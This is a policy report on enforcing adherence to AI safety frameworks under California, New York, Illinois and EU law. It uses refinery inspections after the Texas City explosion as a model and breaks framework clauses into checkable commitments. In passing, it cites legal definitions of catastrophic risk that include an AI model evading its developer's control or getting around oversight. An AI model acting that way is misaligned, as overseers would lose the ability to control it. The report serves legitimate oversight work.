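# Enforcing Adherence to Published Safety Frameworks under Frontier AI Laws

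## What the frontier AI laws require and who enforces them

Frontier AI laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe. For example, if a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that a senior officer will read the results before release, the law makes both promises binding. But the company writes the framework, runs the tests and keeps the results on its own computers. If its staff skip half the tests to meet a launch date, the published framework won't show it, so someone outside the company has to find out and be able to prove it.

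Adherence means that a developer follows its own published framework. The implementation gap is the difference between an organisation's written safety program and what it does. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily when California legislated. The statutes mostly add an obligation to follow them.

### The duty in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The core provision of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework on its website. Because the framework is published, outsiders can hold the developer to it. SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because the developer must also implement the framework and comply with it.

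The framework duty applies to few companies. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer, and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the framework duty, but they must still publish basic facts about their models, report critical safety incidents (four kinds of serious event that the act defines) and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a new, well-funded company with little revenue could train a very powerful model without being subject to the framework duty.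 By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

Catastrophic risk is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Many other concerns about AI, such as bias and job losses, fall outside the definition.

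The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards, and industry best practice, into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively in-house;
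5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the trained numbers that make up the model) against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that ensures the company carries all this out;
10. assessing and managing the risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

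Internal governance bears most directly on whether a company follows its safety framework. If the company names who checks the tests and who can delay a release, an enforcer knows whom to question.

A developer can break this part of the law by publishing a deficient document, for instance one that omits internal use, or by publishing a good document and not following it. The penalty clause expressly covers the second case, listing a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This kind of breach is far harder to see from outside.

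The developer can also change its framework without official approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully drop a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it explains the change publicly. The published version may be out of date for up to 30 days. Anyone judging adherence has to establish which version applied on the day of the decision in question.

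### Transparency reports and quarterly summaries

SB 53 creates two regular flows of information about what a developer has done under its framework, one public and one confidential.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. It may put all of this in a system card, the long technical document developers commonly publish alongside a model.

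The requirement to summarize "other steps" is probably the most useful part of the act for an enforcer, because it makes the company explain, for each model, how it followed its framework. A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about implementing or complying with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anyone can compare the framework with the transparency report online, but this check is limited because the report contains only summaries and the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify any redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

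Transparency reports also don't cover the period when a developer uses a model only in-house. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use triggers no report, however capable the model is. Confidential summaries partly cover this period. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

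Because the provision refers to "any" assessment, it covers assessments that exist and does not by itself require the company to make one. That obligation has to come from the company's framework, which must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use. If the framework commits the company to an assessment every quarter and no summary arrives, the state has good reason to start asking questions. A missing summary is little evidence of noncompliance if the framework is vague about timing.

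### No required level of safety

SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, name a test that it must pass, or give any official the power to stop a release because the model is too dangerous. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

Two hypothetical developers could both describe how they approach the risk of helping a novice make a pathogen, one by committing to withhold any model that gives substantial help, and the other by promising that its leadership will consider the results of relevant evaluations. If both then release the same dangerous model, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have, provided its leadership considered the results. The developer that made the more careful commitment therefore carries more legal risk, which gives developers an awkward incentive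 to keep their commitments vague.

The duty still matters, because a large developer's customers, staff and competitors read its framework, and an embarrassingly thin one would damage its reputation. But an enforcer who proves that a developer followed its framework perfectly has shown only that the company did what it said it would do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law has nearly the same text as California's but took longer to finalize. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

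The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's framework duty with a small change in wording that could matter a good deal. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A New York enforcer can therefore argue that a framework written in generalities does not comply. Whether a court will agree is unknown because the law is not yet in force.

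New York also requires a form of registration. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names the company, its main owners and the people who will answer official inquiries. These developers share the cost of administering the act. They also need the regulator's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas a California developer may choose a reasonable alternative itself.

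Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Its thresholds and ten matters again match California's, and its main addition is a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no later date for transparency reports and quarterly summaries. Read literally, it therefore requires large developers to publish summaries of assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires them to have frameworks. In practice, they will already have frameworks because of California's law. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare many of them at once.

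Because the laws overlap, developers' compliance programs built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the risk directly. A company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, track serious incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue test. The Act also covers a broader range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to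 fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

In the EU, safety frameworks are covered by the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies may sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. They also commit to sending a report on each model and an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the enforcement body within the European Commission, whereas American enforcers start with the public version. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to deal with the risk.

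A company therefore breaks the AI Act by failing to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whereas it can break SB 53 by departing from its own framework. A signatory that ignores its framework weakens its claim to have met the AI Act's duty. A company that never signed has the same duty and must show another adequate way of meeting it. This makes the European case harder to summarise, but it means a company cannot satisfy the Act merely by promising very little and keeping the promise.

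The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Law | Who must have a framework | Start date | Enforcing body | Is following one's own framework a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
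| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with group revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
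| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Code signatories whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office | Indirectly: the Act requires the provider to assess and mitigate risk, and the Code commits signatories to implement their frameworks |

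### The enforcing offices

In all three states, only the Attorney General can go to court over a breach of a framework. Competitors and members of the public cannot sue under these acts. If an Attorney General lacks the staff, expertise or willingness to bring a case, no one else in that state can enforce the duty to follow the framework.

The Attorney General also does not always receive the information. In California, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. SB 53 lets that office pass incident reports and employees' reports to other state agencies. It has no such provision for internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. These summaries are the best regular evidence about unreleased models, but the Office of Emergency Services cannot sue, and the Attorney General, who can, has no express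 right to see them. New York avoided this problem by letting its regulator forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries, and requiring it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, incident reports go to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency, and the confidentiality rules for internal-use reports bind both.

New York's regulator looks like the strongest of the state bodies on paper. It will be a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience of examining companies. The office can write rules, including rules that require more reporting or oblige developers to submit their frameworks. California and Illinois gave their emergency agencies no such general power. However, the New York office can impose penalties itself only over the disclosure statement and its associated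 fees. If a developer violates its framework, the office has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

Attorneys General can also use other laws, which SB 53 leaves intact. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, which shows that an enforcer is willing to act against one of the largest developers. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. That accusation is close to the subject matter of SB 53, but a state can also make one like it under general law against unfair business practices.

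The EU AI Office has much wider formal powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The state acts contain nothing comparable to that last power. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail to resolve a concern. That may be a sensible way to learn how a company works, but private dialogues give outsiders little basis for judging whether companies are adhering to their frameworks.

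### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Federal law could still override all three state acts, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws by other means. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement, under which a state law such as Colorado's AI Act would be overridden where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

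Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. No court had settled the question by the end of November. But pressure can change state law even without a ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending.

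Legislation is the more serious prospect. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went straight to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The three state acts cover almost exactly these subjects, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on what counts as new.

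Trahan has since become more supportive of state laws. In a summary issued on 19 November, her office calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would fall. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast that change, although they think a federal standard has become possible. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Under a federal floor, somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is not obvious when one law has stricter audits and another has a regulator that can write new rules.

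## What refinery inspectors found when they compared written programs with practice

American oil refineries have worked under a comparable law, the process safety management (PSM) rule, since 1992. It requires any plant that holds more than a set quantity of listed dangerous chemicals to write and carry out a program to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued the rule three years after an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Since then, inspectors and accident investigators have documented in detail how a company can have a full set of safety documents that its staff don't follow.

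### A rule that leaves the methods to the company

PSM is a performance-based rule, which means it sets a goal or requires a program and lets the company choose how to comply.

In a *hazard analysis*, a team studies a process, works out what could go wrong and may recommend new safeguards. The company must address the recommendations promptly and document what it did about each one. It can reject a recommendation only if it records why.

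For *mechanical integrity*, the company writes procedures for inspecting, testing and repairing its equipment. It can choose which accepted engineering practices to apply, which may include its own internal standards, but it must follow the ones it chooses. For example, OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) explains that the American Petroleum Institute's piping code sets a maximum of five years between thickness measurements on the most dangerous class of pipe. A refinery that adopts the code must keep to that interval.

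*Management of change* applies when a company changes its chemicals, equipment or procedures. The company must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and who authorised it, and must train the affected staff before the unit restarts.

SB 53 works in a similar way, but PSM also imposes some requirements directly. For example, a refinery must correct defective equipment regardless of what its written program requires.

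### The startup procedure at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews.

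The refinery's written procedure for this job required operators to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet and to leave a valve on automatic so that liquid could drain to storage. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The level sensor covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and technicians had not calibrated it properly.

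The crew ignored the procedure, as operators had in most earlier startups. The investigators obtained the control system's records of all 19 startups since April 2000, including the fatal one. In 15 of them, operators filled the tower beyond the sensor's range, and in eight they ran it that way for more than an hour. Operators kept both the liquid level and the pressure within their limits in only one startup.

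The operators kept the level high because it swung sharply during startup and could damage the furnace if it fell too low. Nobody had revised the procedure to deal with the swings. Managers had access to the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told the investigators they were unaware of the deviations from the procedure.

BP's policy required a hazard review before anyone changed a startup procedure. In practice, management let staff write "not applicable" beside any step and carry on. Staff had also marked an outdated version of the procedure as current.

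Another policy required managers to sign a checklist before startup confirming that all nonessential workers had left the area, but nobody carried out any of the policy's steps. Following it would probably have saved the 15 people who died. They were all contractors who weren't needed for the startup, working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum at the base of the stack.

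Better adherence would not have fixed everything, because some of the documents were wrong. The teams that analysed the unit's hazards in 1993, 1998 and 2003 all missed the danger that the tower could overfill and send liquid out through the stack, so BP could have carried out every recommendation they made without removing that danger.

### Why OSHA had not found the problem

OSHA's plan for enforcing the rule relied on comprehensive inspections. Inspectors would check that each element of a program existed and met the rule, then verify it through interviews, samples of data and observation in the plant. The plan was sensible, but OSHA hardly carried it out. The Chemical Safety Board found that between 1995 and March 2005, OSHA's federal staff made nine such planned inspections nationwide, none of them at a refinery. State agencies that run their own programs made 48, six of them at refineries.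 Federal staff also made 21 unplanned inspections at refineries, but these usually follow an accident or a complaint and cover less.

Texas City had received one planned PSM inspection, in 1998, although OSHA's records showed ten deaths at the site in 20 years.

OSHA lacked qualified inspectors. An official in its Houston South office said the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety management (PSM) team, which had three or four inspectors. OSHA also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, and the rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average. Injury rates mostly count common accidents such as falls, so a plant can lower its rate while its pressure valves go unchecked.

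Other regulators did much more. Britain's regulator spent 80 to 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries. In Contra Costa County, California, five engineers inspected 48 hazardous facilities every three years. This is encouraging for a state with a small budget for AI enforcement, since a few specialists can cover a short list of companies.

### How the 2007 inspection campaign worked

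In June 2007, after fining BP heavily over the explosion, OSHA began a national campaign to inspect refineries. It planned 81 inspections over two years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Launches Campaign Against Refineries' Chemical Releases* (2007).

OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), which gave inspectors their instructions, includes a section headed "Emphasis on Implementation Over Documentation". OSHA had found that refineries and large chemical plants typically had extensive paperwork but had not adequately put it into practice, so inspectors had to ensure that companies "do what they have committed to do in their PSM documentation". An enforcer of AI safety frameworks could adopt that instruction almost unchanged.

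OSHA's older comprehensive inspections were open-ended and could take months. To reach more sites, OSHA gave its inspectors two lists of questions. The first was fixed and public, and covered subjects such as relief valves, piping, operating procedures and follow-up on audit findings. The second was secret and changed every few weeks. Inspectors used the version in force on the day they arrived, so a refinery could not prepare for its specific questions. OSHA accepted that this method might find fewer violations per inspection.

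The document requests were also well designed, because they limited the burden on the company and prevented managers from picking out their tidiest files. Inspectors first asked for an inventory, such as every pressure vessel in a unit or everyone who operated it, and then chose which files to see. They read the training records of five randomly selected employees and asked for the original design calculations for five relief valves they had chosen. They divided three years of repair orders into open and completed, and they asked for the last two compliance audits along with proof that the company had corrected the faults.

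Managers also had to explain what the worst accidents would be and which controls would prevent them. On a walk through the plant, the team compared these explanations with what it saw and asked workers' representatives and contractors where the program was failing. It then selected one or more units to examine closely, considering each unit's age, chemicals and past incidents, as well as the views of lead operators. OSHA warned its teams not to rely too heavily on such factors, because a recent refinery disaster had happened in a unit that people thought was one of the safer ones. If inspectors found several deficiencies, they could extend the inspection to other units.

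Every team needed a leader with advanced training and experience in chemical safety. OSHA scheduled only 40 percent of the inspections for the first year so that it had time to train more people. States with their own programs did not have to join the campaign, and OSHA left out refineries it had already approved under its voluntary safety schemes. Leaving out those refineries saved effort, but it meant relying on an earlier judgement about their safety.

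### What the inspectors kept finding

The campaign ran for about four years. In 2017 OSHA added refineries to a wider inspection program for chemical facilities, citing 24 significant refinery enforcement cases as justification, according to a summary by the consultancy ABS Group, *OSHA CPL 03 00 021 PSM Covered Chemical Facilities NEP*.

OSHA names five elements that drew the most citations: process and equipment information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, mechanical integrity, and management of change. That ranking partly reflects what inspectors had been told to ask about, and it doesn't measure whether the inspections made refineries safer. But the individual violations closely resemble what investigators found at Texas City.

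Many refineries had no working system for resolving the recommendations of their hazard-analysis teams, and in many instances the unresolved items were more than five years old. Repairs were also delayed. At one site, staff had left repair orders marked "fix today" or "ASAP" open for a week or longer. At Texas City, managers had completed only 33 percent of the actions arising from incident investigations by the end of 2004. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said a required study of relief valves was 12 years overdue on the day of the explosion, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007).

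A high completion rate doesn't prove much either. Texas City's maintenance staff had authority to close a repair order even when nobody had done the work. Before relying on the completion rate, an inspector has to pick some closed orders and check that the repairs were made.

OSHA found that many operators, like the Texas City crews, departed from written procedures that no longer matched the work. It also issued many citations for tasks that had no written procedure. The companies' paperwork was less complete than the campaign's instructions had assumed, so inspectors still had to check that the documents existed.

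Sometimes the company had collected the right data but had not acted on it. Refineries measure the thickness of pipe walls to see how fast they are corroding. Inspectors found cases where these measurements showed the metal getting thicker, which corrosion cannot cause, and the employer had not investigated.

PSM requires a compliance audit every three years, and the Texas City refinery had them in 2001 and 2004. Auditors from other BP sites spent a week there each time, concentrating on management systems and doing little to check what workers did. Even so, in 2001 they reported out-of-date procedures, changes made without review, and hazard recommendations still open from 1993. In 2004 they reported that design documents for many relief valves did not exist and that staff had known this for about ten years. Better auditing would have helped, but managers had also failed to fix the problems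 the auditors did report.

These weaknesses extended beyond one site. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned former Secretary of State James Baker to lead a review of all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP's management system did not ensure timely compliance with the company's own safety standards. BP's auditors had mainly checked that the required systems were in place, and the same findings recurred from audit to audit.

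BP's executives saw injury rates fall and concluded that process safety was improving. The Baker Panel said this gave the company a false sense of confidence about the risk of a major accident. The reporting system made the problem worse by combining figures from different refineries as they moved up the company. The formal reports that reached the head of the refining and marketing division no longer showed how each refinery was doing.

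The two investigations differed on the role of cost-cutting. The Chemical Safety Board blamed it, citing targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005. The Baker Panel, whose remit excluded the causes of the explosion, said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety spending to save money. The difference may not matter much to an enforcer, because a skipped inspection looks the same in the records whether executives refused to pay for it or nobody checked that it was done.

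The attention after 2005 did not end serious accidents at the refineries the panel had reviewed. The Toledo refinery later had a fatal release and fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on that accident referred back to Texas City, according to the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspecting a refinery is less different from inspecting an AI company than it looks, because some of the best evidence at Texas City was digital. A refinery inspector can see a corroded pipe or a trailer parked beside a vent stack, while an AI enforcer who walked through a data centre would learn almost nothing about whether staff had tested a model for its ability to help build a weapon. But without the control system's records at Texas City, the crew's mistakes on the day of the explosion might have looked like an exception.

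AI developers do much of their safety work on computers, so they should have plenty of similar records. If a framework promises a particular test before every release, an enforcer could compare the test dates with the release dates for the last ten releases. This would show whether staff had run the tests on time, but not whether they had tried hard to find dangerous behaviour.

Accident history is a more serious difference. When OSHA began its campaign, it could point to 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries since 1992. AI enforcers have no comparable record to help them judge which commitments matter most. They will be tempted to use whatever is easy to count, such as how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. That figure could improve while a company skipped its tests for rare and catastrophic misuse, much as falls and cuts became less common at Texas City while the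 equipment deteriorated. Enforcers would do better to count overdue tests and unresolved recommendations, which directly show whether the company is running its program.

Refineries also have engineering codes that specify how often to measure a pipe and how large a relief valve should be. AI developers have no standards as settled for how thoroughly to test a model. It is therefore easier for an enforcer to prove that a developer skipped a test than that it ran an inadequate one. But established codes can also help a company defend equipment that a regulator considers unsafe. In 1992 OSHA cited a vent stack similar to the one at Texas City as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco, which owned the refinery at the time, argued that the design was consistent with industry standards.

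OSHA had to choose among thousands of plants, but there are so few large frontier developers that a state could examine all of them every year. It would still have to choose which models and commitments to check, and it should keep that choice unpredictable. If enforcers always ask about a company's best-known model, staff will learn to keep good records for that one.

AI models change faster than refinery equipment. The hazard analyses at Texas City were five years apart, which might be tolerable for a steel tower but is too long for a model that the company may replace within months. An AI enforcer would have to measure delays in weeks and check whether the developer had resolved each recommendation before the release it concerned.

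Management of change therefore matters even more for AI, and it should cover the organisation as well as the model. BP had cut the refinery's central training department from 28 people to eight. The PSM rule did not require BP to assess how reorganisations and budget cuts would affect safety, and BP did not do so. A developer could make the same mistake if its framework requires a new risk assessment whenever the model changes, but not when the company halves the team that runs the tests.

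## Turning a published framework into commitments that can be checked

Before an enforcer can compare a company's conduct with its safety framework, they have to work out exactly what the company promised. This was easier for refinery inspectors, because a piping code gives an interval in years and a startup procedure gives a level in feet. AI developers mix firm promises with background, hopes and general principles, often in the same paragraph. The enforcer has to turn the framework into a list of statements that are each true or false for a particular model on a particular date.

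### How to build the list

The enforcer first has to choose the right document, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have two. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May. Its older, better-known *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary document probably hasn't breached the duty to follow its framework, but it might still have broken SB 53's separate ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

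The enforcer then goes through the document sentence by sentence and records five things about each commitment:

- the trigger, meaning the event that starts the duty, such as a release or a test result;
- the required action;
- the person or committee responsible;
- the deadline;
- the record that the action should leave, such as a signed report or dated minutes.

A blank entry is useful too, because it shows the enforcer what to ask. If the framework doesn't say who is responsible for a test, the enforcer should ask the company before an accident happens, because afterwards several managers may each say it was somebody else's job.

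A framework's verbs help to separate promises ("we will test") from aspirations ("we aim to test"). Descriptions in the present tense are harder to classify, because describing a habit in ordinary English doesn't commit anyone to keeping it up. OpenAI wrote much of its legal framework this way, saying that models "undergo" evaluations and that the company "implements" mitigations. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and then to comply with the framework, so an enforcer has a good argument that a description of routine practice is binding. The company's lawyers may well disagree, so the enforcer should list these sentences separately and avoid basing a whole case on them.

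The last step is to mark whatever depends on the developer's judgement. The usual signs are words such as "appropriate", "sufficient", "material" and "where feasible". These words weaken a commitment, but an enforcer can often still check whether somebody made the judgement, when they made it and what evidence they had, even if proving the judgement wrong would be very difficult.

### An invented commitment

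A framework might say, "Before we release a model with high cyber capability, a team outside development will test its safeguards, and the safety committee will review the results." An enforcer would have to check at least six separate statements in that sentence, even though it sounds precise.

| Statement | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Before the release, a named person decided whether the model had high cyber capability | Signed decision with the test results attached |
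| The testers neither worked on the model nor reported to its developers | Organisation chart and staff assignments on the test dates |
| They tested the same safeguards that the company released | Version numbers in the test report and the release log |
| They finished before the release | Computer timestamps of the tests |
| The committee had the results before the release | Document access log |
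| The committee discussed the results before the release | Dated minutes |

The capability decision matters most. If nobody decides that the model has high cyber capability, none of the other duties begins, and the company's files will show no missed step. The company should therefore record a decision for every model, including those it considers safe.

Suppose the testers report on 8 May, engineers replace one of the filters on 11 May, the committee meets on 13 May and the company releases the model on 14 May. The dates are in the right order, but the third statement is false because nobody has tested the new filter. An enforcer who compared only the dates would miss this.

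The sentence also commits the company to less than it seems to. The safeguards don't have to pass the test, and the committee doesn't have to approve the release. If its members read terrible results and do nothing, the company has still complied. The sentence also sets no minimum amount of testing, so a single afternoon of testing might be enough. An enforcer can't add these requirements but can encourage the company to write a better sentence, such as "Nobody may release the model until the safety committee has approved the release in writing, after reading a test report on the final safeguards."

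"Release" also needs a definition, because the term might or might not cover giving the model to a few trusted customers or letting the company's own staff use it.

### Real clauses

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a fairly checkable clause. The company conducts a "critical capability assessment" before it first deploys a new frontier model externally, to measure whether the model is near a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. The clause has a clear trigger, action and deadline, and the assessment should leave a record. A footnote allows the company to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, for example to a small number of trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. The framework doesn't name this body, so an enforcer would have to ask who it is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls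 the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. Both criticisms seem fair.

The clause on how much risk Google DeepMind will accept is much harder to check. The company deploys a dangerous model externally only if it judges that its mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An enforcer could prove that the company released a model without making this judgement, but would struggle to prove that the remaining risk was unacceptable.

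OpenAI's legal framework has a similar mixture. The company promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, which anyone with access to the assessment can confirm. But its main sentence on outside experts begins "We may solicit and obtain input", so OpenAI complies whether or not it consults anyone.

Under another clause of its framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An enforcer can ask for this document, check that it predates the release, and find out whether any of those conditions has since occurred.

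The voluntary Preparedness Framework is easier to check. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The company then documents the group's decision and reasoning. But the framework is much less exact about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticized the safeguard sections for generally not stating a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

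Anthropic's voluntary policy, in the version effective from 8 July 2026, has separate sections on the timing of its risk reports, on redactions and on outside reviewers' access. An enforcer could check promises on these subjects against dates and names. Anthropic says its legal document contains a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do and explains its approach to mitigations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects that the tiers carry no binding mitigations. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their promises. If this critic's reading is right, an enforcer can check that Anthropic assigned a model to a tier, but not that it then took any particular precaution.

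A clause with a numerical limit can be checked only if the company also says which models the limit covers. Gallagher reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI responded that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Clauses about competitors

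Some developers reserve the right to do less if their competitors do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is doing so. It is easy to check whether OpenAI has announced a change, but OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk. OpenAI's legal framework has no equivalent clause.

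Google DeepMind treats competitors' conduct as one factor in an ordinary risk assessment. If a similarly capable model is already public with few mitigations, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning has some merit, since withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere may not protect anyone. But the company could relax its safeguards on this basis in an internal document without outsiders learning of it. An enforcer should ask to see every assessment in which a competitor's weaker safeguards affected the result.

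Anthropic's policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Gallagher reports that in version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026), the company dropped its central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

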